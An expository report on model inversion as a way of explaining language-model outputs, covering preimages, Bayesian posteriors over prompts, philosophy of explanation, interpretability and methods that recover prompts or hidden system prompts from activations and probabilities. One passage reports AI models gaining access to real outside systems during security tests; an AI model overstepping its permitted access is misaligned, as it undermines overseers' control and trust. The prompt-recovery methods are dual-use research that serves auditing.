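# Model inversion as an explanation of why a model produced an output

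## Model inversion and the question it might answer

Model inversion means inferring a model's input from an output, embedding or internal activation that the model computed. This reverses the ordinary use of a machine-learning model, which goes from an image to a label or from a question to an answer. Inversion seldom identifies a single input, because many inputs can lead to the same output. Researchers have used it since the 1980s to examine neural networks, and attackers can use it to extract private data.

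Model inversion might also explain why a model behaves as it does. An input-side explanation identifies the inputs that produce or change a behaviour, without describing the computation in between. The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which explains behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that cause it. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines that field's aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

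### What a language model computes

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The sequence of tokens it receives is the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. After "The quick brown fox jumps", most of the probability should fall on "over". The software around the model then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete.

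The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose "over the lazy dog" is four tokens long and the model assigns each token a probability of 0.974 given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of these, about 0.90. The probability that the model gives output y on input x is called the likelihood.

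Activations are the internal vectors that the network computes at each layer on the way to the logits. An embedding is a fixed-length vector that a model computes to represent a whole text, typically so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Inversion can start from any of these, but they provide different information. For example, a response shows only which tokens the model produced, while the next-token probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were.

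### Four meanings of "why this output?"

If a chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice and the developer asks why, the developer may just want to know what the customer typed. Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, treat inversion as the recovery of a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The strictest measure of success is then exact recovery, with every token in the right order. Skapars, Manino and colleagues, in *How did you even make it say that?*, list reproducing bugs and exposing false claims about what a model has written as cases where someone needs a missing prompt.

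Often, though, an auditor already has the prompt. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The investigators had the transcripts, so they did not need to recover the exact prompts, but they still had to work out why the models had acted as they did.

The developer with the medical chatbot might also be asking which inputs would produce such advice. It might take one odd phrasing, or any question about the drug might do it. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by looking for prompts that lead to a similar response, even if they differ from the original. Nazir and Morris also use the word inversion, but a method can do well by one standard and badly by the other, because a prompt that reproduces the advice perfectly may have nothing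 in common with what the customer typed.

The question may instead be what smallest change to the input would have altered the output. For example, would the advice have been different if the customer had mentioned her age? The answer is a counterfactual explanation. Anthropic's investigators did something similar when they edited transcripts, for instance by adding hints that the internet connection was real or simulated, and reran the model from that point to see whether it still took the harmful action. Their edits were not minimal, and they warn that an edited transcript cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment.

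Finally, the developer may want to know what computation turned the prompt into the advice. Mechanistic interpretability studies such computations, but its main focus is somewhat different. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates the question of why a model made one particular decision with an older line of research, on methods that attribute a decision to parts of the input. It describes mechanistic interpretability as driven by the broader question of how a model solves a general class of problems. Anthropic did apply mechanistic interpretability tools to its incidents, including one that turns activations into paragraphs of plain language, but the company cautions that this tool can confabulate. Its investigators put more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, even though both depend on a model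 knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

Model inversion most directly addresses the questions of which input produced an output and which inputs would produce it. An auditor who has the transcript already knows the input, so only the second question remains.

### From the preimage to the posterior

The complete answer to "which inputs would produce this?" is a set called the preimage. For a function f and a set O of outputs, the preimage contains every input x for which f(x) lies in O. *PREMAP* (2024) illustrates the idea with a small network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1" is a region that can be drawn on paper, the part of the square where lot 1's score is at least as high as each of the other three.

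Engineers want such sets for practical reasons. For example, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, look for the positions and speeds from which an object steered by a network will hit an obstacle one step later. Computing the exact set is intractable in general, so they compute a somewhat larger set that provably contains it. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe the problem as #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Prompts are even less manageable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, too many to check one by one.

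There is also a difficulty with the definition. The usual conversion from logits to probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every prompt can in principle yield every response, and the set of prompts that *can* produce "over the lazy dog" is the set of all prompts. Suhail, Naidu and their co-authors therefore build a tolerance into their definition:

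X_y = { x : S(p(·|x), y) ≤ ε }

Here S compares the responses the model tends to give to prompt x with the target response y, and ε is the largest mismatch that still counts as a match. (They call S a similarity measure, but in this inequality it has to behave like a distance.) Similarly, the ε-preimage of a given activation is the set of inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of it. Somebody has to choose ε in both cases, and a larger ε includes more inputs.

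Even with a sensible tolerance, a set treats all its members alike. A prompt that thousands of people type every day counts once, and so does a string that nobody will ever type. Bayes' rule weights them:

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′)

The prior p(x) is the probability of the input before anyone has seen the output. The likelihood p(y|x) comes from the model. The denominator sums over all candidate inputs x′. The result is the posterior p(x|y), the probability of each input once the output is known.

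*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the output "over the lazy dog". A model may produce it by continuing "The quick brown fox jumps" or by following the instruction "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". This report adds a hypothetical third prompt, a string of nonsense tokens that happens to force the same output. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity these three prompts are the only candidates.

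| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% |
| "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" | 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% |
| Nonsense string | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.999 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | effectively 0 |

The nonsense string has the highest likelihood, so a search that maximises likelihood alone would return it and miss the ordinary sentence that accounts for almost all of the posterior. Li and colleagues note that popular search methods often return gibberish in practice. They train a second model to approximate the posterior, and add a term to their objective that favours fluent prompts.

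If the prior of the "Repeat after me" prompt is raised to 10⁻⁶, as might suit a group of users who like to make chatbots repeat things, the two products become 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the posterior splits about 48 to 52. The model's likelihoods and internal computation haven't changed, but the explanation of its output has moved from "it completed a famous sentence" to "it may just as well have followed an instruction to repeat". A posterior over inputs depends on both the model and the population of prompts, so anyone who offers one as an explanation has to specify the population.

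Li and colleagues use the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt as their prior. This requires no usage records, but text with high probability under the model is not the same as what people type into a chatbot. An auditor concerned with ordinary customers would do better with a prior drawn from usage logs. An auditor concerned with attackers should give strange strings far more weight than either source would. If the auditor already has the prompt, the input is no longer uncertain, and the posterior is useful only as a description of how the output usually comes about.

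### Where inversion came from

The earliest work did not use a prior. Linden (1992), in a short history posted to a neural network newsgroup, named a 1986 paper by Williams as the first he had found. Williams trained a network on NETtalk, a database for converting English text to speech, and ran the mapping in reverse. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and starts from some input. It measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the *input* to reduce the error, and repeats. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the same idea independently and reported that the result was not unique and depended on the starting input.

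An explanation that varies with an arbitrary starting point is of little use. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) observed that a given output generally has infinitely many inversions, and they let the user specify which one to compute, such as the one nearest to a chosen reference input. This made the choice explicit but did not show which inputs were likely to occur.

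Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, added a prior for images. They took the vector that an image-recognition network computes for a photograph and searched for images with nearly the same vector, while penalising extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. From the final layer they obtained several different reconstructions that the network represented almost identically. The average mismatch at that layer was 8.5% with the strongest of three smoothness penalties and 5.3% with the weakest, so, as with the nonsense string, the match improved when the search favoured natural images less. With a much weaker penalty, the reconstructions were still very accurate but looked almost nothing like natural images.

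Outputs can also carry more information about the input than their purpose requires. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to invert the first, and could reconstruct an image's colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

Model inversion can reveal private information. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an earlier attack on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knows a patient's dose and other details and wants to infer a genetic marker. For each possible value of the marker, the attack multiplies the likelihood (how well the model's prediction would fit the known dose) by the prior (how common the patient's values are in the training data), then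 picks the value with the highest product. The paper's new attack takes a person's name and a face-recognition system that returns confidence scores, and searches for the image that scores highest for that name. Against the simplest of three systems, the more skilled human judges used the recovered image to pick the right person from a line-up nearly 95% of the time. The image was a face that the system strongly associated with the name, rather than a copy of any particular photograph.

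Later, *Language Model Inversion* (2023) found that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the prompt.

Researchers have disagreed about whether inversion amounts to explanation. Saad and Wunsch (2006), in *Neural network explanation using inversion*, thought it could explain a network. Their algorithm used inversion to extract rules from a trained network as flat boundaries through the input space, and a user could make the rules match the network as closely as desired by accepting more complicated ones. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, distinguish inversion, which characterises a model's behaviour in aggregate, from explanation, which gives the reasons for one specific prediction. Mahendran and Vedaldi made a related distinction, writing that their method was meant to find what information an output preserved,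 whereas a rival technique traced back through the layers to find how the output arose.

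## When a set of inputs counts as an explanation

Part of that disagreement is about what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have several well-developed accounts of this. A set of inputs qualifies fairly easily under some of them, while others have stricter requirements.

### What would have been different

*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that an explanation has to answer "what if things had been different" questions. For example, a good explanation of the electric field around a charged wire also gives the field if the wire were bent into a circle, and shows that swapping copper for iron would make no difference. By this test, a falling barometer reading does not explain a storm. Turning the dial by hand does not bring on a storm, and the two go together only because a fall in air pressure causes both.

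Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention. An intervention that tests whether X affects Y must be the only reason X changes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Changes to a prompt fit this definition unusually well. If the developer of the medical chatbot suspects that the customer's age would have mattered, she can add it to the prompt and leave the model and its settings alone. She should run both versions many times, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random.

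An edit can still change more than the feature being tested. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) mentions that a gardener's high-pressure hose can damage a plant, so that its growth no longer reflects the amount of water. Similarly, adding "I am 80 years old" to a prompt also makes it longer and more personal, and either change might alter the advice.

Woodward's account also shows why an input can produce an output without explaining it. In a well-known example he borrows, a man takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since men don't get pregnant without them either. Now suppose an inversion method finds a thousand prompts that lead to the dangerous advice, and all of them are polite. Politeness may be as irrelevant as the pills. The complete preimage would show whether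 politeness matters, because any prompt missing from it gives some other output. A developer who has only a sample of successful prompts also has to try rude ones to find out.

Explanations of this sort can be very shallow. One of Hitchcock and Woodward's examples is that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. Another is a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

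Hitchcock and Woodward count a formula as explanatory, but "only minimally so", if it correctly predicts how modest changes in water and fertiliser affect a plant. A theory of the plant's physiology would be deeper, because it would still hold in conditions where the formula fails. Within its own range, the formula may be more accurate than the theory. Hitchcock and Woodward say this is often true of low-level generalisations in biology and the social sciences. Explanations of a model's output in terms of its inputs are much like the formula.

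They rule out relationships that hold only at scattered points, which they compare to a broken watch that is right twice a day. An explanatory relationship must still hold when the actual case changes slightly. A list of nonsense strings would fail this test if each string forced the output but stopped working when one token changed.

Preimages that mix different kinds of input raise a related problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Michael Strevens would not accept "a rock or a sonic boom" as a single explanation of why bottles shatter, because the physical processes are too different. The famous sentence and the "Repeat after me" instruction both lead to "over the lazy dog", but the processes involved may also be too different for a single explanation. If so, someone has to divide the preimage to get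 two explanations.

### Why this rather than that

Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, accounts for this by noting that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" The explanation is then whatever made the difference between what happened and the alternative, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when another country with a drought did not. India's failure to store enough food may explain that difference.

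For the chatbot, "Why did it recommend a high dose rather than a low one?" and "Why did it recommend a dose rather than send the customer to a doctor?" may have different answers, even though the prompt and the output are the same. The developer can't answer either question from a list of prompts that all lead to the dangerous advice, because none of them leads to the foil. Lipton admits that real cases seldom involve just one difference between the fact and the foil, and he leaves open how to deal with several. The developer can partly avoid this problem by writing pairs of prompts that differ in only one place.

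Psychology supports the emphasis on contrasts. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, usually to explain why the event happened rather than a particular alternative. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles and similar animals. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" only has to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger.

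Miller's other conclusions give inversion less support. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation, and a posterior over inputs is a statistical statement. He also argues that showing someone a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything to them, which applies to both a diagram of a network's internals and a list of prompts. However, his evidence is mainly about which explanations people look for and accept. He allows that a less likely explanation may sometimes be more convincing, so people's satisfaction with an explanation does not prove that it is true.

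### Levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr held that a complex information-processing system needs explanations at several levels, which are only loosely related. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. A digital computer can do this with a fast step-by-step algorithm, and a laser with photographic plates can do it with a quite different parallel one, but the computation is the same. Marr considered the theory of the computation the most important level and the most neglected, and argued in *Vision* (1982) that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers.

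This helps the case for inputs somewhat. "The model recommends a dose whenever a question names the drug" is a claim about what the model computes, and it can be true whatever algorithm the model uses. But Marr also complained that the brain research of his day described the behaviour of cells and people without explaining it. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces the later version of the scheme, which has three levels. The top level covers the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate, the middle covers the representation and algorithm, and the bottom covers the physical machinery. A list of inputs is evidence about the top level, but someone still has to work out from it what the computation is for.

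Lipton (1991), in *Contrastive Explanations*, describes a causal model of explanation in which a cause explains an event, and a mechanism explains why that kind of cause has that kind of effect. Smoking may explain a person's cancer, but explaining why smoking causes cancer requires describing what happens in the body. By this standard, a prompt can explain why the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, but not why prompts of that kind lead to such advice.

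### Five criteria

Together these accounts suggest five criteria for an explanation of a model's behaviour, whether it cites inputs or internal computation:

- It is true of the model. An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe what drives the behaviour.
- It predicts the model's outputs on new inputs, at least within some range around the case in question.
- It isolates the feature that mattered, so that politeness gets no credit for an effect of the drug's name.
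- It is short enough to grasp.
- It supports intervention on the model, meaning that it correctly predicts what will happen if someone retrains the model or edits its activations.

An explanation's predictive power can conflict with how easy it is to understand. A complete preimage would be true and would predict every output within the chosen tolerance, but for a language model nobody could read it. A single pair of prompts is easy to understand and may isolate the feature that mattered, but it is a weak basis for predicting the model's response to a third prompt.

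### The case for explaining by inputs

The prompt is a cause of the output in Woodward's sense, because changing it can change the output. Anyone who can run the model can vary the prompt and test claims about its effect. If someone claims that every question about a particular drug leads to dangerous advice, a single question that reliably gets safe advice refutes the claim. Testing claims about the model's internals, however, requires access to its weights or activations, and usually a theory of what they represent.

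Few other sciences can test their explanations so directly. Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. Doctors who want to know why Smith developed paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, would like to compare him with Smith as he would have been without paresis. Since they can't, they compare him with Jones, who is similar but healthy. The chatbot's developer can come much closer to the ideal, because she can change one word and rerun the same model with the same weights and even the same random numbers.

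Lipton also discusses backward questions, which go from an effect to what must have come before it. He agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that these tend to have less definite answers than forward ones. For example, if a match had not lit, it is unclear whether anyone would have struck it. Inversion also goes backwards, from an output to an input, so it has the same uncertainty and needs a prior. But the developer can check each candidate input by running it through the model to see whether it produces the output.

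### Two programs with the same behaviour

The main objection to input-side explanation is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, two programs might label numbers "odd" or "even". The parity program divides the number by 2 and checks the remainder, while the table program looks up the answer in a stored list covering 0 to 99. Within that range the two always agree, so the preimage of "odd" is the same 50 numbers for both. For either program, the obvious explanation of why it labels 37 "odd" is that 37 is odd, and that 36 or 38 would have come out "even".

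This is true of both programs only as a claim about how the output depends on the number. "The program worked out that 37 is odd" is a claim about mechanism, and it is false of the table program, which never computes a remainder. It is easy to mistake one kind of claim for the other.

The mechanism matters more when the investigator has only part of the preimage, for example after testing only 0 to 99. Suppose both programs also accept larger numbers, and the table program answers "even" when it has no entry. The programs then disagree on every odd number above 99. The parity program labels 101 "odd", while the table program labels it "even". Anyone who had read the code could have predicted this. Testing 101 would also have revealed it, but another program's table might run to 9,999, and no finite set of tests can rule out a table that covers every number tested.

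Now suppose the programs accept only the numbers from 0 to 99 and the investigator has tested every one, so knowing the mechanism cannot improve any prediction about the program as it stands. Knowing it helps only to predict what happens if somebody changes the program. Flipping the table's entry for 37 makes one answer wrong. The parity program has no entry for 37, and swapping its two labels, an equally small edit, makes all 100 answers wrong.

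Woodward describes the same kind of situation using equations. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, p and q are inputs, while u and v are quantities inside the system:

u = p + 0.5v
v = q + 0.5u

Solving these for u and v gives another pair of equations that refers only to the inputs:

u = (4/3)p + (2/3)q
v = (2/3)p + (4/3)q

If p is 3 and q is 0, both pairs give u = 4 and v = 2, and they agree for every other choice of inputs too. They disagree when someone sets u directly to 10 and leaves the inputs alone. In that case v rises to 5 under the original pair but stays at 2 under the solved pair, because u does not appear in the solved equation for v. If the original pair describes the real system, the solved pair gives an explanation in terms of the inputs that is right for every choice of inputs but wrong about v when someone changes u directly. Woodward prefers whichever system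 of equations accurately predicts the results of a wider range of interventions.

A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone can test, so investigators almost always have only part of the preimage. Developers also retrain their models, which changes the models' internals. The objection therefore applies in both ways, but it does not make input-side explanations worthless. On Woodward's account, a relationship can explain within the range where it holds, even if nobody knows exactly where that range ends.

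### Mechanistic accounts are also partial

Researchers cannread a neural network's algorithm the way a programmer reads the code of the parity program. Instead, they propose a simplified account of the computation and judge it largely by how well it reproduces the network's behaviour. Several different accounts may reproduce that behaviour equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations for the behaviour of one tiny network. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then searched all its circuits, meaning parts of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. That makes about 45,500 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible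 with one another. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. This gave 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

These networks were far smaller than a language model, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. A large model that has learned many functions might therefore have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

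Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar problems in small language models, including one that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Researchers often take a result like this as evidence that a group of neurons matters. But when Yavuz gave the 12 selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The model's performance depended on some signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that the signal was related to the particular city.

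Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as one that leads through Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the villain Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero could make a model prefer "Simba" as its answer. Across three models, this kind of swap worked in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the answer alone. In those 17 cases, it would be true to say that the 12 neurons changed the answer, but this would not identify a unique mechanism.

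*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. The paper's rival circuits were also not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one researchers choose.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept one that allows prediction and control. Input-side and mechanistic explanations would then face the same tests, and a mechanistic account would get no credit merely for describing the model's internals. The mechanistic approach would still have one advantage, which is that investigators can change activations directly. Yavuz did this with the capital-city neurons and found that they carried no detectable information about the question. An investigator who could only change the prompt could not have run that test.

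## Theory: what can be inferred about an input from an output

A language model's full activations carry far more information about the prompt than the 12 neurons Yavuz tested. In theory, the vector the model computes at the last token identifies the whole prompt, and so do the next-token probabilities. The text the model then writes usually does not contain enough information to identify the whole prompt.

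### Why different prompts get different activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. At every layer, such a network computes one activation vector per token, which depends only on that token and the tokens before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from that vector.

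Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors, even though several of the network's operations can turn different vectors into the same one, for example by rescaling them to a standard size. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. If a model is injective in this sense, the exact preimage of an activation it has produced is a single prompt.

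"Almost surely" means with probability one. A dart thrown at random at a square has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal, because a line has no area. Similarly, a set with no volume in higher dimensions has measure zero. The proof shows that the weights that make two prompts collide form a set of measure zero.

Take two prompts, s and s′, and let r be the last-token vector and θ the network's weights. The squared distance between the two vectors is

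h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0. A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations. This makes h real-analytic, meaning that around every point a power series reproduces it exactly. A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout one region and nonzero in another. Either it is zero everywhere, or its zeros have measure zero.

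To rule out that the two prompts collide for every choice of weights, it is enough to find one choice that separates them, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, they choose weights that make the last vector record that token. If the prompts differ earlier, they choose weights that make the last position copy from the first position where the prompts differ. That leaves only the case where the weights that cause a collision have measure zero, so random initial weights avoid them with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs of them at once.

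After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that the weights cause a collision is still zero. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This update is real-analytic too, and it can't map a region of weight space that has volume into a set that has none.

### Exceptions and collision tests

The theorem requires smooth components, and all 18 of the well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use suitable activation functions. Someone could still engineer a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings (here, the vectors that represent single tokens as they enter the network), so that the model processes both tokens identically. Von Strauss (2025) also notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the mathematics doesn't cover some common training practices, such as clipping gradients and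 using low-precision updates.

A more basic problem is that computers store numbers with finite precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the last-token vector has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits per entry, it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 2⁶⁷⁹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 4,000 tokens. There are more prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector.

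Anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two vectors less than 10⁻⁶ apart, their threshold for a collision, in any model. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001, a thousand times that threshold. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

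Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, can cause collisions, depending on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding activations merges nearby vectors directly, whereas rounding weights produces a slightly different network that may separate prompts just as well.

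### Recovering the prompt

Even if only one prompt produces a given activation, someone still has to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, finds it from the activations at every position in a layer. Their example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt "a b". The activations below are invented, and each is a single number for simplicity.

| Position | Observed activation | Activation for each candidate | Recovered token |
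|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | "a": 0.31; "b": 0.56; "c": 0.12 | a |
| 2 | 0.85 | "a a": 0.40; "a b": 0.85; "a c": 0.77 | b |

SipIt runs the model on candidate first tokens until one reproduces the first activation. It then keeps that token, "a", and tries candidates for the second token in the same way. The whole search takes at most six checks. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes at most a million checks, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

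SipIt takes this little computation only because it has the activation at every position. The first activation depends on the first token alone, so SipIt can confirm "a" before searching for the second token. An investigator who had only the last activation, 0.85, would have to guess both tokens together, and a guess with one correct token might produce an activation far from 0.85. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last activation is enough in principle to recover the input, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

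SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of the small language model GPT-2, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses a different search on GPT-2, again with the activations at every position. The search starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's activation nearly matches the observed one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens, tests them in order of distance, and keeps the first that reproduces the activation.

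On ten-token excerpts from web pages, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it could test up to 2,000 tokens per position. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%. The failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. SipIt was 27 to 47 times faster and made no errors on the 100 prompts used for the comparison.

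The slower method also lets an investigator detect a failed recovery without seeing the original text. After a wrong token, the mismatch between the reconstructed and observed activations grows, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction.

### Probabilities and sampled text

Outsiders rarely have access to a model's activations, but some can see its next-token probabilities. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to these probabilities. The proof is nearly the same, except that the hand-built weights must now give the two prompts different probabilities as well as different last vectors. Hu and colleagues therefore choose weights that give each prompt a different most likely token. It follows that different prompts almost surely produce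 different next-token distributions. Telling prompts apart this way requires the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary, and the caveat about finite precision still applies.

A sampled response contains much less information, since the relationship between prompts and responses is, as Suhail and colleagues put it, many-to-many. A large collection of responses can make up for some of this. Hu and colleagues consider responses that a model generates under a hidden system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Suppose someone scores each candidate prompt s by how improbable it makes the responses, using the average of −log p(y|x, s) over user queries x and responses y. If s* is the true prompt, then for each query the expected score is

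H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p_s)

where p* and p_s are the distributions of responses under s* and s. The first term is the randomness of the responses themselves, which is the same for every candidate. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the candidate's distribution is from the true one, and is zero only if they are identical. By the extended theorem, this almost surely happens only when s is the true prompt.

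That result is about an average over unlimited data. Suppose the true prompt gives the token "over" a probability of 97%, a rival gives it 96%, and an investigator records only whether each sampled token is "over". A single "over" favours the true prompt by odds of just 1.01 to 1. The divergence is about 0.0014, so it takes roughly 3,200 samples to reach odds of 100 to 1. Real data also departs from the theory because, as Hu and colleagues point out, software often excludes unlikely tokens, and researchers filter the responses. They use the result to motivate a search for hidden prompts, not to guarantee that the search will succeed.

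### Information present and information used

If the medical chatbot's developer has lost the transcript, she could recover the customer's message by exactly inverting the activations, but this would not show which part of the message led to the dangerous advice.

In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The predicted next token was always "dog", yet all the last-token vectors were distinct. Exactly inverting any of these vectors would return both the Wikipedia passage and the sentence about the fox, even though swapping one passage for another did not change the predicted token.

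Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because when a method fails to extract something about the prompt from an activation, the information is still there. But injectivity also makes a successful extraction less informative about what the model uses. If a vector determines the prompt, it determines every property of the prompt, including whether the letter "e" appears an odd number of times. A powerful enough decoder could extract that property whether or not the model used it.

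Researchers already face this difficulty with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an accurate probe does not show that the property affects the output, since later layers may not use that information. A better test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 using a method called amnesic probing, and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

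A model's activations can contain information that its output does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer could still identify the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain activations in the final layer, but replacing those activations did not affect the predictions. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even where probes could recover little about the count.

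Mechanistic interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers often test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by matching the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. So a match is informative only if we assume something about how the network encodes information.

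An input-side explanation can avoid the problem by describing a class of inputs instead of a single prompt. The 10,000 prompts about the fox form such a class. The Wikipedia passage varies across them, but the last sentence and the answer stay the same, which suggests that the answer depends on the last sentence. Changing that sentence would test this.

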